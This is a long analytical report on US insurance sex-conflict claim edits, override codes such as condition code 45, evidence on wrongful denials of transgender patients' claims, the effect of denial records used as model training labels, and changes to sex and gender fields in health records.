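The inpatient sex-conflict edit is very probably still off, because the 2024 manual text ended it with no time limit. CMS's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Annual Update to the Medicare Code Editor (MCE)* (2026), which took effect on 1 October 2026, covers new diagnosis and procedure codes and an edit for unspecified diagnoses, but contains no instruction to restore the sex-conflict edit. That omission is weak evidence on its own, because CMS's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2025 Annual Update to the Medicare Code Editor (MCE)* (2024) did not mention that the edit was about to end.

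Outpatient release notes are more informative because they list changes by edit number. New diagnosis codes take effect each October, and the lists behind a working sex edit must be updated to match. In October 2019, CMS updated its diagnosis checks for "validity, gender, and external cause". CMS's *October 2025 Integrated Outpatient Code Editor (I/OCE) Specifications Version 26.3* (2025) updated the checks for validity and external cause but not the one for sex, so the outpatient sex edits were almost certainly still off at that point.

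### Insurers that kept the codes

Medicare's decision did not change the programs that other insurers run. Priority Health, a Michigan insurer, last updated its *Gender-specific services and condition code 45* in June 2025. The document still followed the process that CMS had set out in 2009 and deleted in 2024. Priority Health applied this process to all its commercial, Medicare and Medicaid plans. It automatically denied a claim if the member's recorded gender did not match a sex-specific service, unless the provider had added code 45.

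Priority Health also let members phone customer service to declare themselves transgender or transitioning. It would not change a member's recorded gender to get a claim paid, but after the call it reviewed the member's conflicting claims instead of denying them automatically. This was a form of abstention, and one call covered later claims as well. However, patients had to know that calling would help, and they had to tell an insurer's call centre about their gender history.

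Mountain Health Co-Op's *Billing for Gender Discordant Claims* (2024) took effect in September 2024, a month before Medicare's inpatient edit ended. The insurer required both the KX modifier and condition code 45, explaining that CMS "normally rejects" mismatched claims and that these codes get them past its edits. Its example was a transgender man whose claim for a medically necessary pelvic examination might be rejected. The insurer kept this explanation when it reviewed the policy in July 2025, although the explanation was by then out of date for hospital claims.

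State programmes adopted the codes too. In *Use Modifier KX or Condition Code 45 for Claims for Transgender Individuals* (2017), Nevada Medicaid asked for them on claims for services provided from 1 January 2017. It promised to reprocess coded claims from the first five weeks if its system had handled them wrongly. Nevada presented the codes as consistent with a new federal rule against discrimination in health coverage.

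The federal health department issued that rule in 2016 under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans sex discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. The rule barred insurers from refusing transgender patients a service because their recorded gender differed from that of the people who usually receive it. A federal court in Texas blocked enforcement of the gender-identity provisions on 31 December 2016, the day before Nevada's requirement began to apply. The department repealed them in 2020 and issued similar ones in 2024. A federal court in Mississippi suspended the new provisions before they took effect, then struck them down in October 2025. That ruling left Section 1557 in place, so patients can still argue that the statute forbids denials based on recorded gender, but they cannot cite a regulation that specifically addresses them.

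Even where such a rule applies, an override code only partly satisfies it, because the insurer's program still rejects a valid claim submitted without the code.

### The age checks that remain

Medicare still checks whether a patient's age fits the diagnosis. The Code Editor allows newborn diagnoses at age 0, paediatric diagnoses from 0 to 17, maternity diagnoses from 9 to 64 and adult diagnoses from 15 to 124. CMS presumes that either the age or the diagnosis is wrong in cases such as a five-year-old with an enlarged prostate or a 78-year-old who gives birth. The outpatient editor also checks age. CMS's *October 2024 Integrated Outpatient Code Editor (I/OCE) Specifications Version 25.3* (2024) updated the lists for these age checks six months after the sex checks ended.

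The age edits use the same reasoning as the sex-conflict edit, but the claims they flag are probably more likely to be errors. A recorded birth at age 78 is much more likely to be a typing mistake than a real event. Age is also a number, so CMS can move a limit that stops too many valid claims. CMS reset the maternity range to 9 to 64 in October 2019. The sex-conflict edit had no limit to move, so CMS could only shorten the edit's lists, allow exceptions or switch it off.

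Even so, some age limits do not fit the diagnoses they govern. The paediatric list in the 2022 edition of *Definitions of Medicare Code Edits* includes "Shaken infant syndrome, sequela". A sequela is a lasting effect of an earlier illness or injury, so a 30-year-old can have one. The claim would fail even though the patient's age and diagnosis were both correct. The manual's instructions for age conflicts include no override code and require the hospital to enter the proper diagnosis or age, both of which are already on the claim.

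If a contractor checks claims in batches after querying Medicare's records, the comparison uses the age in those records rather than the hospital's figure. The contractor could then return a claim because of a wrong birth date in Medicare's records, even though the hospital had entered the right one.

CMS tells hospitals to enter a false age when the true one is too high for the field to hold. If a hospital reports an age over 124, the contractor asks whether it is a mistake. If the age is confirmed, the hospital enters 123 instead. This gets the claim through, and the practical harm is negligible because no one is reliably known to have lived past 122. But anyone who later finds 123 in the data cannot tell whether it is the patient's real age.

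### The override as a design

The 2009 overrides avoided that kind of false entry. A hospital could leave a correct M in the sex field and use a code elsewhere on the claim to explain the conflict. The edit could still catch mistakes in claims without the code.

How well this works depends on how many valid claims carry the override. In the earlier illustration of 400 billing errors and 600 valid claims, 60 per cent of the rejections were wrong. If billing staff add the override to half of the valid claims, the edit still rejects the other 300, and 43 per cent of its rejections are wrong. If they add it to nine in ten, the edit still rejects 60 valid claims, and 13 per cent of its rejections are wrong.

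These figures are based on the assumption that nobody adds the code to a claim that contains an error. A clinic that added it automatically to every conflicting claim would stop getting refusals of this kind, but the edit would no longer catch any of the clinic's mistakes.

The rule documents set out what CMS told contractors and providers to do, but not where Medicare's claims fell in this range. They do not record how many billing offices knew about the codes, how many changed the sex field instead, or how many patients paid the bill themselves or went without care. They also give no count of the real mistakes that the sex-conflict edits caught. The documents are therefore not enough to determine what Medicare gave up in 2024, or whether it should have acted sooner.

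The design makes some failures easy to predict, because a sex conflict is still presumed to be an error unless somebody declares an exception. A billing clerk may know about condition code 45 but see only an M and a list of procedures, and a transgender man who knows whether he has a cervix has probably never heard of the code. Unless somebody puts this information together before the claim is sent, the hospital learns of the problem when the claim comes back. Staff also have to remember the code every time, because it is entered on the claim and not in the patient's record.

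The override is itself a category, and some valid claims do not fit it. The outpatient editor's male-only list included triptorelin, a hormone drug that doctors use for both prostate cancer and endometriosis. A woman who received it for endometriosis could trigger the edit even if she was not transgender or intersex, and CMS had provided the override only for patients who were. Code 45 would also be wrong for a woman whose record says M because of a clerk's mistake, since it would get her claim paid without correcting the record.

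Medicare has other exception codes that describe an event instead of a person. The outpatient editor rejects two medical visits on the same day to the same department unless the claim carries code G0, which marks the visits as separate. CMS's example is a patient who goes to the emergency room with a broken arm in the morning and returns later with chest pain. A similar code for sex conflicts could have shown that the patient has the organ concerned, which is the fact the decision depended on, without requiring anyone to declare the patient's gender history.

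The edit for unspecified diagnoses, which flags certain codes that do not specify which side of the body is affected, also requires a reason. A hospital that cannot supply the side enters one remark if it was unable to obtain the information, and another if the doctor could not determine the side because of the nature of the disease. The contractor can then distinguish missing information from a case that the more specific codes cannot describe, whereas code 45 indicated only that it should ignore the conflict.

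## How often valid claims are refused: denial records, surveys and interviews

Measuring how often a sex-conflict edit refuses valid claims requires the refused claims, the insurer's reason for each refusal, and independent evidence of whether the patient had the organ concerned. Research so far has lacked at least one of these. Claims databases contain millions of refusals but no information about anatomy, and transgender patients often cannot tell why an insurer refused to pay. The closest figure comes from a 2022 survey, in which 5 per cent of transgender adults who had sought sex-specific care said their insurer had refused to cover it because they were transgender. This is a share of people rather than claims, and it does not give the error rate of any edit.

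### Denials among ten million claims

*Social Determinants of Health and Insurance Claim Denials for Preventive Care* (Hoagland, Yu and Horný, 2024) has the largest set of denial records, drawn from 10.3 million US claims for preventive care from 2017 to 2020. The 1.5 million patients were aged 18 to 65 and had private insurance through an employer or the marketplaces created by the Affordable Care Act. That law requires insurers to cover many preventive services in full, so a denial can leave a patient with a bill for care that should have been free.

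Hoagland and colleagues report that insurers denied 1.34 per cent of claims, but their table shows 33,564 denials among 2.5 million visits, and one visit can produce several claims. The most common reason, affecting 0.67 per cent of visits, was that the plan did not cover the service as billed. Billing errors affected 0.51 per cent. Fewer denials involved lapsed coverage or a second insurer, and some visits had more than one reason for denial.

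These rates are low compared with the 17.3 per cent average that Hoagland and colleagues cite for one common tier of marketplace plans. Preventive care rarely needs approval in advance, and they left out denials that affected only the doctor's payment. The 1.34 per cent also includes correct refusals as well as wrong ones. Many insurers, for example, cover one wellness visit a year and may correctly refuse a second.

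The study does not measure sex-field conflicts. An insurer might have recorded one as a billing error if the clinic left off a modifier, or as a benefit denial if the plan covered the service only for women. The published categories do not separate these cases from other denials. Cervical screening, the running example, is not one of the seven services the study covers.

Contraceptive visits are one place to look for valid claims that were refused. Every visit in the data has the patient's sex recorded as male or female, although race is missing for 29 per cent. Patients recorded as male account for 21,994 of the 591,143 contraceptive visits, or 3.7 per cent. Some may be transgender men, others may be women wrongly recorded as male, and a few may be men who received a service that the billing codes count as contraceptive. The article's tables do not give a denial rate for these visits, and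 a researcher would also need to know which patients had a valid claim.

Hoagland and colleagues did compare denial rates by income and race:

| Group | Denial rate | Rate in comparison group | Adjusted odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household income under $30,000 | 2.11% | 1.02% (income of $100,000 or more) | 1.43 |
| Asian | 2.72% | 1.13% (non-Hispanic white) | 1.54 |
| Hispanic | 2.44% | 1.13% (non-Hispanic white) | 1.16 |
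| Non-Hispanic Black | 2.04% | 1.13% (non-Hispanic white) | 1.19 |

The last column compares the odds of a denial after adjustment for type of service, insurer and the patient's area. Hispanic patients had more than twice the denial rate of white patients, but their adjusted odds were only 16 per cent higher. Most of that gap is therefore associated with where patients live, who insures them and what care they receive. For billing errors alone, an adjusted difference remained for Black patients and for households with incomes under $50,000, but not clearly for Asian or Hispanic patients.

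The race data are partly inferred. The company that supplied them combined self-reports with health records, then applied an algorithm that uses a patient's name and location. Random errors in these labels would hide part of a real gap between racial groups, while errors related to location could exaggerate it. Adjusting for area reduces this exaggeration, but Hoagland and colleagues used the first two digits of the postcode, which can cover an entire state.

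Doctors resubmitted only 32.4 per cent of denied claims, which is the study's most important finding for anyone who reuses denial records. Part of the denied claim remained unpaid in 93 per cent of cases, and the median unpaid amount was $385. Presumably some patients paid the remainder and some doctors wrote it off.

### What transgender patients report

*Health and Wellbeing* (Rastogi, Menard and colleagues, 2025) presents the health results of the 2022 US Trans Survey, which 84,170 transgender adults completed online. One question asked whether an insurer had refused "gender-specific healthcare because I am trans" in the past year. Of the 25,899 people for whom the question was relevant, a weighted 5 per cent said yes, compared with 13 per cent in the 2015 survey. The share reporting a refusal for routine care fell from 7 to 3 per cent.

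The question covers refusals produced by sex-conflict edits, but also other kinds. A patient with a refusal letter may not know whether the cause was the sex field, a missing modifier or a deliberate exclusion. The survey would also miss a patient whose clinic fixed the claim before anyone sent a bill, and it counts someone with five refusals the same as someone with one.

Some survey answers do identify the field involved in a refusal. The National Women's Law Center's *U.S. Transgender Survey Highlights Disparities in Healthcare Access for Trans Americans* quotes a respondent to the 2015 survey who, while at college, had asked an insurer to list them as male. The insurer then refused to cover a routine Pap smear, the same kind of service as in the invented claim.

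The fall from 13 to 5 per cent might reflect the 2016 federal rule on transgender patients, wider use of override codes, or a change in who answered. Rastogi and colleagues warn that the two surveys had different samples and cannot show how any individual's experience changed. Both were open to any eligible transgender person who heard about them. The archive entry for the earlier data, *2015 U.S. Transgender Survey (USTS)*, notes that the sample may not represent the country's transgender population. The 2015 survey's organisers recruited through transgender organisations, support groups, health centres and online communities.

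Rastogi and colleagues weighted the 2022 answers by age, race, education and region. Weighting cannot correct for differences between respondents and non-respondents within those groups. The direction of the resulting error is unclear, because a bad experience with an insurer might make someone more willing to respond, while contact with a support group might help them avoid a refusal.

Some patients avoid care, so insurers never have the chance to refuse them. In 2022, 24 per cent of respondents had avoided seeing a healthcare provider in the past year because they feared mistreatment as a transgender person, and 28 per cent had done so because of cost.

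A refusal also depends on whether the patient has updated the record. A transgender man whose insurer lists him as F will pass the check for cervical screening, but may fail it once the insurer changes the entry to M. In the National Center for Transgender Equality's *2015 U.S. Transgender Survey*, 67 per cent of respondents had no identity document or record with the gender they preferred. Of these, 32 per cent could not afford the change and 25 per cent worried that they might lose benefits or services. Among non-binary respondents in the same position, 88 per cent said neither male nor female fitted them.

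The first of these reasons leaves an outdated value in the record, while the last is a categorical misspecification. The fear of losing benefits has some basis. In a focus group for *Patient Perspectives on Gender Identity Data Collection in Electronic Health Records*, a young woman said that people stopped misgendering her once her state identity card listed her as female, but that her public insurance then stopped covering her oestrogen and she paid $225 for a vial.

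The number of valid claims in conflict will therefore rise if more people update their records and insurers keep their edits. Insurers refuse some of these updates, however. In the 2022 survey, 16 per cent of those who had sought a change to their recorded gender said their insurer would not make it. The summary by Rastogi and colleagues gives 12 per cent, but their table lists that figure for name changes.

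### How many plans used the gender marker

The survey cannot show how many insurers had such a check. In *Health Insurance Coverage of Recommended Gender-Affirming Health Care Services for Transgender Youth*, Dowshen, Christensen and Gruschow (2019) looked for it in the documents of 36 insurance plans used by patients of a children's hospital in Philadelphia. In July and August 2016, student researchers searched the insurers' websites as a customer might, reading benefit summaries, member manuals and drug lists. Twelve plans flagged or denied services according to the patient's gender marker: seven of the 22 commercial plans and five of the 14 Medicaid plans.

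One booklet offered Pap smears to "female Members". A drug list classed a testosterone gel as male-only and a contraceptive injection as female-only.

The figure of one plan in three could be too low, because insurers build edits into their claims software and need not mention them in a booklet. It could also be too high. The examples that Dowshen and colleagues give include a drug search page that only asked for the customer's sex, and a booklet's reference to female members does not prove that the insurer would reject a man's claim. They did not examine claim decisions, and the plans came from a single region. The federal rule on transgender patients was only a few months old at the time, so insurers may have changed their documents since.

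### What clinics do to get paid

*Sexual Orientation and Gender Identity Data in Oncology* (Gold, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports on 62 interviews conducted at 23 US cancer centres between September 2022 and August 2023. An interviewee at a large academic centre said that its billing software takes information from the patient's main record and does not allow some procedures if a transgender patient's legal sex is male. Staff therefore change the legal sex temporarily to complete the billing.

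An interviewee at a large academic centre also described insurers refusing to pay for scans because ovarian cancer "isn't a valid diagnosis in a man". For some patients the insurer had denied everything, and staff spent a lot of time arguing on the phone. These patients had been diagnosed with cancer, so a delayed scan could matter far more than a delayed payment.

Neither interviewee mentions an override code, although Medicare had accepted such codes since 2010. The staff may not have known about the codes, or the insurers may not have recognised them. In the first case, the centre's own software blocked the procedure, so a code designed for the insurer's program might not have helped.

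The interviews are good evidence that staff at some centres change the field, but they don't show how often. Gold and colleagues chose the centres for variety, not as a random sample, and asked mainly about collecting data on sexual orientation and gender identity. They don't report how many interviewees had changed a record for billing. The interviews took place before Medicare switched off its sex-conflict edits in 2024, so some staff may no longer need to change the field for Medicare patients.

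In interviews for *I just felt supported*, transgender patients described a similar workaround, in which family planning clinics billed insurers under the patient's sex assigned at birth, for instance when a transgender man had cervical screening. This caused problems when the insurer had a different sex on record. A 23-year-old transgender woman had to phone her insurer to explain an apparent error.

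The difficulty extends beyond American billing codes. One patient interviewed in France for *The expectations of transgender people* said that health insurers sort medical procedures into men's and women's, so a man cannot have a gynaecological consultation. The French social welfare system does not depend on gender, and the study attributes the reimbursement problems to local administrative practices.

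### Why claims data cannot supply the denominator

Counting refusals in transgender patients' claims could avoid the weaknesses of surveys and interviews, but these patients are hard to identify in claims data. In *Utilization and Costs of Gender-Affirming Care in a Commercially Insured Transgender Population*, Baker and Restar (2022) searched a database covering more than 200 million people for patients with two transgender-specific diagnosis codes at least 30 days apart. In 2019 this method identified 411 people per million members, or 0.04 per cent. The population surveys they cite, which ask people directly, give between 0.1 and 2.0 per cent.

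If an insurer with a million members refuses valid sex-specific claims from 20 transgender members in a year, the calculated share of transgender members affected depends almost entirely on which estimate of how many members are transgender the researcher uses.

| Source of the estimate | Transgender members | Share with a wrong refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis codes | 411 | 4.9% |
| Lowest survey estimate | 1,000 | 2.0% |
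| Highest survey estimate | 20,000 | 0.1% |

The researcher would also have trouble finding the 20. A transgender man who has never sought gender-related treatment has no such diagnosis code, so a study limited to members with a code would leave him out of both the numerator and the denominator. Members with a code may well differ from him in how often they see a doctor and how well they know the billing rules.

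Trends in the refusal rate are no more reliable. The number of members with these codes rose from 178 per million in 2010 to 411 in 2019, as governments and insurers removed restrictions on transgender care. If the newly identified members had fewer refusals than those identified earlier, the refusal rate would fall even if no insurer had changed its edits.

The database also does not show which members' claims an edit would stop. Its sex field records members as male or female, and Baker and Restar could not tell whether this meant current gender or sex assigned at birth. Even a perfect count of transgender members would omit others whose valid claims could be refused, such as intersex patients and women wrongly recorded as male.

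An overall denial rate is of little use here because so few patients have a transgender diagnosis code. At 411 per million, about 1,000 of the 2.5 million visits that Hoagland and colleagues studied would be by these patients. If insurers had refused all of these visits instead of none, the overall denial rate would be only 0.04 percentage points higher.

### Denial records as training labels

An insurer that trains a model on its past decisions will usually use each claim's final status as the label. In the earlier illustration, 600 of the 1,000 rejected claims with an M were valid. If clinics resubmit 32.4 per cent of those 600 with an override code, and the insurer pays them all, 194 become payments. The other 406 stay in the file as refusals, with the same label as real billing errors that nobody corrected. The resubmission rate for sex conflicts may be higher or lower, since the figure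 from Hoagland and colleagues covers denials of all kinds.

An auditor who used reversals to count mistakes would be misled in the same way, finding 194 wrong rejections in 1,000, or 19 per cent, when the true share is 60 per cent.

In prior authorisation, an insurer decides before treatment whether it will pay. Pain News Network's *Medicare Pilot Program Will Use AI* cites an estimate by the Center for Medicare Advocacy that patients and doctors appealed only about 12 per cent of prior authorisation denials by private Medicare plans in 2023. More than 80 per cent of these appeals succeeded. About one denial in ten was therefore reversed, and nearly all the others stood because nobody appealed.

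The success rate of appeals does not apply to uncontested denials, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case. A 2022 federal report found that 13 per cent of denied requests had met Medicare's rules. Neither figure is specific to sex fields.

These errors can also make groups look different in the data. Suppose insurers wrongly refuse 1,000 claims in each of two groups of equal size, and clinics successfully contest half of the refusals in one group and a fifth in the other. The file then contains 500 wrong refusals for the first group and 800 for the second, although the insurers treated both alike. A model given group membership, or a postcode that stands in for it, would predict more refusals for the second group. Hoagland and colleagues suggest that patients who face more denials may also be less likely to appeal them.

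Reports of errors in AI claim review do not yet show this happening with a sex field. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) describes doctors' complaints about a Medicare pilot in six states. The suspected AI errors involve misread clinical details, such as confusing a neck injection with a procedure on the mid-back, not coded fields.

### When the altered field becomes an input

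When a clinic changes the sex field to get paid, it changes the model's inputs as well as its labels. If the 194 claims were resubmitted with an F instead of an override code, the file would still contain only refusals under M, so recorded sex would predict payment almost perfectly.

Other programs may use the same field for care. A 22-year-old man interviewed for *Experiences of Transgender People Reviewing Their Electronic Health Records, a Qualitative Study* worried about laboratory results that always looked slightly abnormal because the laboratory had recorded him as female. Participants in *We Are Doing the Absolute Most That We Can* said providers and insurers automatically recommended care that made no sense for their anatomy. One had this problem with a patient website after legally changing their gender marker.

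The opposite failure, a missing recommendation, can be harder to notice. *Towards Best-Practice Healthcare for Transgender Patients*, an audit of general practice in the United Kingdom, found that fewer than a fifth of patients who had changed their gender marker had suitable reminders on file for screening that the automatic invitations would miss. These patients had changed the marker for their own reasons, but a clinic that changes it for billing could cause the same errors.

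Changing the value back may not correct every copy of it. Participants in the study of patients' health records found that old names and gender markers they had corrected sometimes returned from other systems. If another system copies the temporary F before the clinic restores the M, the F may remain there indefinitely. A routine consistency check would accept the F, because it matches a paid claim for cervical screening, and would flag the correct M.

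An insurer could find some of these changes in its own files. Hoagland and colleagues identified resubmitted claims by matching the patient, provider, procedure and date. An analyst could use the same method to find claims that the insurer refused under M and then paid under F. If the patient's later claims return to M, the F was probably a billing workaround, because a corrected typing mistake would normally stay corrected. The search would miss claims where the clinic changed the field before first submitting them, and the two-thirds of denied claims that nobody resubmits.

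## Changing the sex and gender fields in health records

Health care has tried adding fields to record what a single sex field cannot. In October 2015, US regulators issued a rule requiring certified health record software to include a field for gender identity. Five years later, a large Chicago hospital had this information for only a quarter of the patients who arrived without a planned admission. The government stopped enforcing the rule in March 2025. The standard insurance claim still has a field for the patient's sex but none for gender identity.

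### One field, several jobs

A hospital usually records a patient's sex at registration and reuses the answer for years. In *Implementation of Gender Identity and Assigned Sex at Birth Data Collection*, Thompson, Kronk and colleagues (2021) describe the process at Rush University Medical Center in Chicago. Staff take the patient's legal sex from an insurance card or official identification when they open the record. After that, neither the patient nor the doctor can change it on the page that displays it.

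Several departments then rely on this value, although their decisions depend on different facts. The table uses the case of the transgender man from the screening example, who is recorded as male on all his documents.

| Task | Fact the task depends on | Answer for this patient |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm his identity | Sex on his documents | Male |
| Bill his insurer | Sex on the insurer's file | Male |
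| Interpret his haemoglobin result | His hormone levels | Male range, if he takes testosterone |
| Invite him for cervical screening | Whether he has a cervix | Yes |
| Assign a bed on a single-sex ward | Whatever the hospital's policy specifies | Varies |

If a transgender man's record lists him as M, it gives him the right haemoglobin range but no screening invitation. An F would produce the invitation, but also the wrong range and a mismatch with his insurer's records. *An Environmental Scan of Sex and Gender in Electronic Health Records* (Lau, Antonio and colleagues, 2020) reports that record software has often rejected pregnancy tests or prostate screening for transgender patients who changed their recorded birth sex to match their gender.

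Public agencies have the same difficulty. *Patient Perspectives on Gender Identity Data Collection in Electronic Health Records* gives the example of a person who counts as male under the federal guidelines for a homeless shelter but female for a city transit pass.

Even the meaning of a code varies between databases. Lau and colleagues collected the published definitions of sex and gender in Canadian health records and found 21 different lists of permitted values for sex and 22 for gender. The code U could mean unknown, undetermined, undifferentiated, or a combination of these. The code 3 meant "other" in one list and "unknown" in another, so a program that merged the two databases by code would mix patients whose sex was unknown with patients who were neither male nor female.

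The true number of lists for sex may be 20, because one of the 21 gives 155,939 as the code for female and 133,338 as the code for male, which look more like counts of patients than codes. If they are counts, the mistake is a small example of the problem Lau and colleagues were studying, since a list of only numbers and labels doesn't show what the numbers represent.

### What the new fields measure

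The two-step question asks for the patient's sex assigned at birth and then for their current gender identity. A clinic can count a patient as transgender if the answers differ. A single question misses many of these patients, because a transgender man may answer "male".

In four Chicago focus groups held in 2014 and 2015, 30 transgender and gender-nonconforming people compared a two-step intake form with a single-question form. They generally thought the two-step form was better at identifying transgender patients, including those who do not call themselves transgender. They criticised the single-question form for mixing sex with gender and for its "other" option. Two participants who worked in health care added that the two-step question helps clinics report more transgender patients and obtain related funding.

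The question is therefore a good way to count people, but it does not record which organs they have. The man in the screening example would answer "female" and then "male" whether or not a surgeon had removed his cervix.

An organ inventory is a checklist that records whether a patient has each of several organs, such as the cervix, ovaries, prostate and breasts. The World Professional Association for Transgender Health recommended in 2013 that record systems include one. A program that sends cervical screening reminders can then check the inventory for a cervix and ignore the sex field. This also helps patients who are not transgender. A woman whose cervix was removed in a hysterectomy usually needs no cervical screening, but a program that uses only the sex field will keep inviting her. The inventory can still become outdated if the operation takes place at another hospital.

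The Gender Harmony model from HL7, the health data standards organisation, separates five items: gender identity, name to use, pronouns, recorded sex or gender, and the sex parameter for clinical use. A recorded sex or gender is the value on a particular document, stored with its source, so a patient's passport and birth certificate can have different values without either entry being an error.

The sex parameter for clinical use records how a laboratory or clinic should handle the patient for one purpose. Its values are female-typical, male-typical, specified and unknown. "Specified" means neither typical setting fits and the clinician has supplied other instructions. If the man in the example takes testosterone, his doctor could mark a blood count as male-typical, because testosterone raises haemoglobin, and a pelvic scan as female-typical. Both values would be correct, because each describes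 how to carry out one order rather than his identity.

This design lets each decision have its own value, but a clinician has to choose a value for each purpose, and the laboratory's software has to read it. If the software discards the parameter and looks up the recorded sex instead, the patient gets the same range as before.

### How US rules added the fields and then dropped them

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) sets the federal rules for certifying health record software. It also publishes a core data set, which lists the items that certified systems should be able to exchange.

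| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2015 | Certified systems must be able to record sexual orientation and gender identity |
| July 2021 | Version 2 of the core data set adds both items |
| January 2024 | The HTI-1 rule makes version 3 the new baseline and adds the sex parameter for clinical use, name to use and pronouns, due by 1 January 2026 |
| 20 January 2025 | President Trump signs Executive Order 14168 |
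| 21 March 2025 | ONC stops enforcing the requirements on gender identity and sexual orientation |
| June 2025 | ONC issues version 3.1 of the core data set |
| 22 December 2025 | ONC proposes the HTI-5 rule, which would cut certification requirements more widely |

The 2015 rule covered what software could do but did not require doctors or hospitals to ask the questions. ONC's certification guide, *Patient demographics and observations*, lists seven values for gender identity in the accompanying code set: male, female, transgender man, transgender woman, genderqueer, another category, and a choice not to disclose. A transgender man could correctly pick either "male" or "transgender man", so a count of transgender men would miss those who picked "male" unless it also used the birth sex field.

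Executive Order 14168 made it US policy to recognise two sexes, male and female, and told agencies to remove forms and policies that promote "gender ideology". ONC's *Enforcement Discretion Notices* (2025) explain how the office applied the order to health record software, which independent bodies certify under ONC's supervision. ONC said it would take no action against a body that certified a product without fields for gender identity or sexual orientation, or with a sex field that offered only female and male.

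This was a decision not to enforce a regulation, so developers could keep the fields in their products and hospitals could keep asking the questions. However, a hospital could no longer assume that another hospital's certified software could receive the answers.

The certification guide also lists pronouns and the sex parameter for clinical use as no longer required. Developers had until the end of 2025 to add them, so the government apparently dropped the requirement before it took effect. ONC postponed enforcement of the remaining HTI-1 deadlines from January to 1 March 2026, after a lapse in federal funding shut down its testing tools from 1 October to 12 November 2025.

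ASTP/ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025) gives different reasons for proposing HTI-5: to reduce the burden on developers, remove redundant requirements and prepare for AI systems to exchange data. Its summary of the proposal does not mention sex or gender fields. Public comments closed on 27 February 2026. The change to the gender fields did not depend on HTI-5, because the March 2025 notice had already freed developers from supporting them.

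The government has a reasonable practical argument. A field with two values and one meaning is easier to exchange than the 21 Canadian lists, and developers had spent money on fields that many hospitals left blank. The order rests on a broader view that sex is biological and that federal records should not substitute gender identity for it.

The case for keeping the fields rests on safety and research. A year before the order, *Health-Outcomes and Epidemiologic Research of Transgender Patients Requires Simple, Meaningful Diagnostic Codes* (Sterling, Golos and colleagues, 2024) argued that doctors need correct information about a patient's anatomy at birth and now, and that errors can change a diagnosis. Thompson and colleagues wanted the data for studies of transgender patients' health, including conditions unrelated to transition.

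The disagreement over gender identity has little bearing on the sex parameter for clinical use. A laboratory needs to know which haemoglobin range to apply to a transgender man who takes testosterone, and people can agree on the range even if they disagree about whether he is a man. If his record showed only his sex at birth, the laboratory would apply the female range. The government's objection to gender identity fields is therefore a weak reason for dropping the parameter, although the cost to developers might still be a reason to drop it.

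The guide says that developers no longer have to support "unknown" in the narrower sex field. If a developer removes that value and the field is compulsory, a clerk who registers a newborn of undetermined sex will have to enter a guess.

### Most of the new fields stayed empty

Rush was a favourable place to test the reform. The Human Rights Campaign, an LGBTQ advocacy group, had named it a national leader in the care of LGBTQ patients for 12 years in a row. Until 2019, Rush's staff recorded gender identity in the social history section, which patients could not see and doctors could easily overlook. In 2020 Rush moved the questions to the demographics page, where registered patients could fill in or correct the answers themselves.

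Thompson and colleagues examined the records of all 49,314 patients aged 12 or over who made unplanned visits that year. The gender identity field was empty for 76 per cent of them, and the sexual orientation field for 80 per cent.

Hospitals' own reports make the data look more complete. In the Human Rights Campaign's 2019 index, 53 per cent of 680 participating hospitals said they collected gender identity. Rush was among them, and its answer was true even though it lacked the information for most of its emergency patients.

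Federally funded health centres had similar gaps in 2016. Thompson and colleagues cite a finding that 68 per cent of the centres' patients had no gender identity on record. Sterling and colleagues put the figure at 63 per cent, apparently from the same data, with another 9 per cent of patients declining to answer.

The blanks also distort estimates of how many patients are transgender. Thompson and colleagues identified 100 transgender or non-binary patients at Rush:

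- As a share of the 11,943 patients with a gender identity on file, that is 0.84 per cent, which is above the survey estimate of 0.5 per cent for adults in Chicago.
- As a share of all 49,314 patients, it is 0.2 per cent, which is less than half the survey estimate.

The first figure leaves out the 37,371 patients with an empty field. Doctors known for transgender care may have filled in the field for patients they already knew, which would raise this figure. The second figure counts everyone with an empty field as not transgender. It is probably too low, since some of those patients must be transgender.

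Even so, an incomplete gender field may identify more transgender patients than diagnosis codes, which miss many of them in both emergency records and insurance claims. Sterling and colleagues found such codes on only 0.02 per cent of California's emergency department visits in 2021. The Rush share is about ten times higher, but the comparison is rough because Rush's figure is a share of patients, not visits.

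### Errors in the fields that staff did fill in

Moving the questions to a new page also created errors. A 2020 report on Rush's data listed the sexual orientation of 41 patients as "transgender" or "neither exclusively man nor woman", although neither was a permitted answer.

Thompson and colleagues call one of these patients Doe. His demographics page listed his sex at birth as male, his gender identity as male and his sexual orientation as heterosexual, but the report gave his sexual orientation as "transgender/male-to-female". The phrase apparently came from a note in the old social history section, which the reporting software had matched to the wrong column. The researchers checked three more of the 41 records and found gender information in that section each time. For some patients, the misplaced phrase had replaced a valid sexual orientation in the report.

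Correcting the column would not settle how to classify Doe. He had a history of male-to-female surgery and was taking oestrogen, but his driving licence listed him as male, he looked typically male in his photograph, and his doctors called him "he". Thompson and colleagues counted him as cisgender (not transgender) because he seemed to want the hospital to see him that way. A researcher studying the long-term effects of oestrogen would need to count him as transgender. A program choosing his laboratory ranges would need to know about the hormones, which are not recorded in any of his three demographic answers.

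Nine other patients had contradictory combinations of legal sex, birth sex and gender identity in their records. After reading the full records, the researchers judged three of the nine to be transgender and six cisgender. One of the six was a woman whose record listed her husband's first name as her preferred name. She also took a medicine that doctors often prescribe to transgender women, which may have led staff to recode her as male.

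Such errors matter more in a group this small. If clerks entered the wrong birth sex for one in every thousand of the 11,943 patients with a gender identity on file, they would create about 12 false transgender records, compared with the 100 transgender records that Thompson and colleagues counted. When they checked ten of the 100, they found supporting evidence in five and no evidence either way in four. The tenth patient's recorded gender identity had since changed to cisgender female, which fitted her medical history.

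New code sets can leave people out, as the old one did. *Experiences of Transgender People Reviewing Their Electronic Health Records, a Qualitative Study* describes a non-binary patient who found an alert in their chart that read "transgender patient, FTM" (female-to-male). When they objected, staff said the only options were FTM and MTF. The alert was meant to correct a misleading sex field, but it gave the next doctor different wrong information.

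### Why staff skip the questions and patients avoid them

At Rush, the software prompts staff to ask about gender identity during an unplanned admission but lets them move on without an answer. Thompson and colleagues suggest that staff may skip the questions because they are short of time, they are uncomfortable, or the patient is unconscious.

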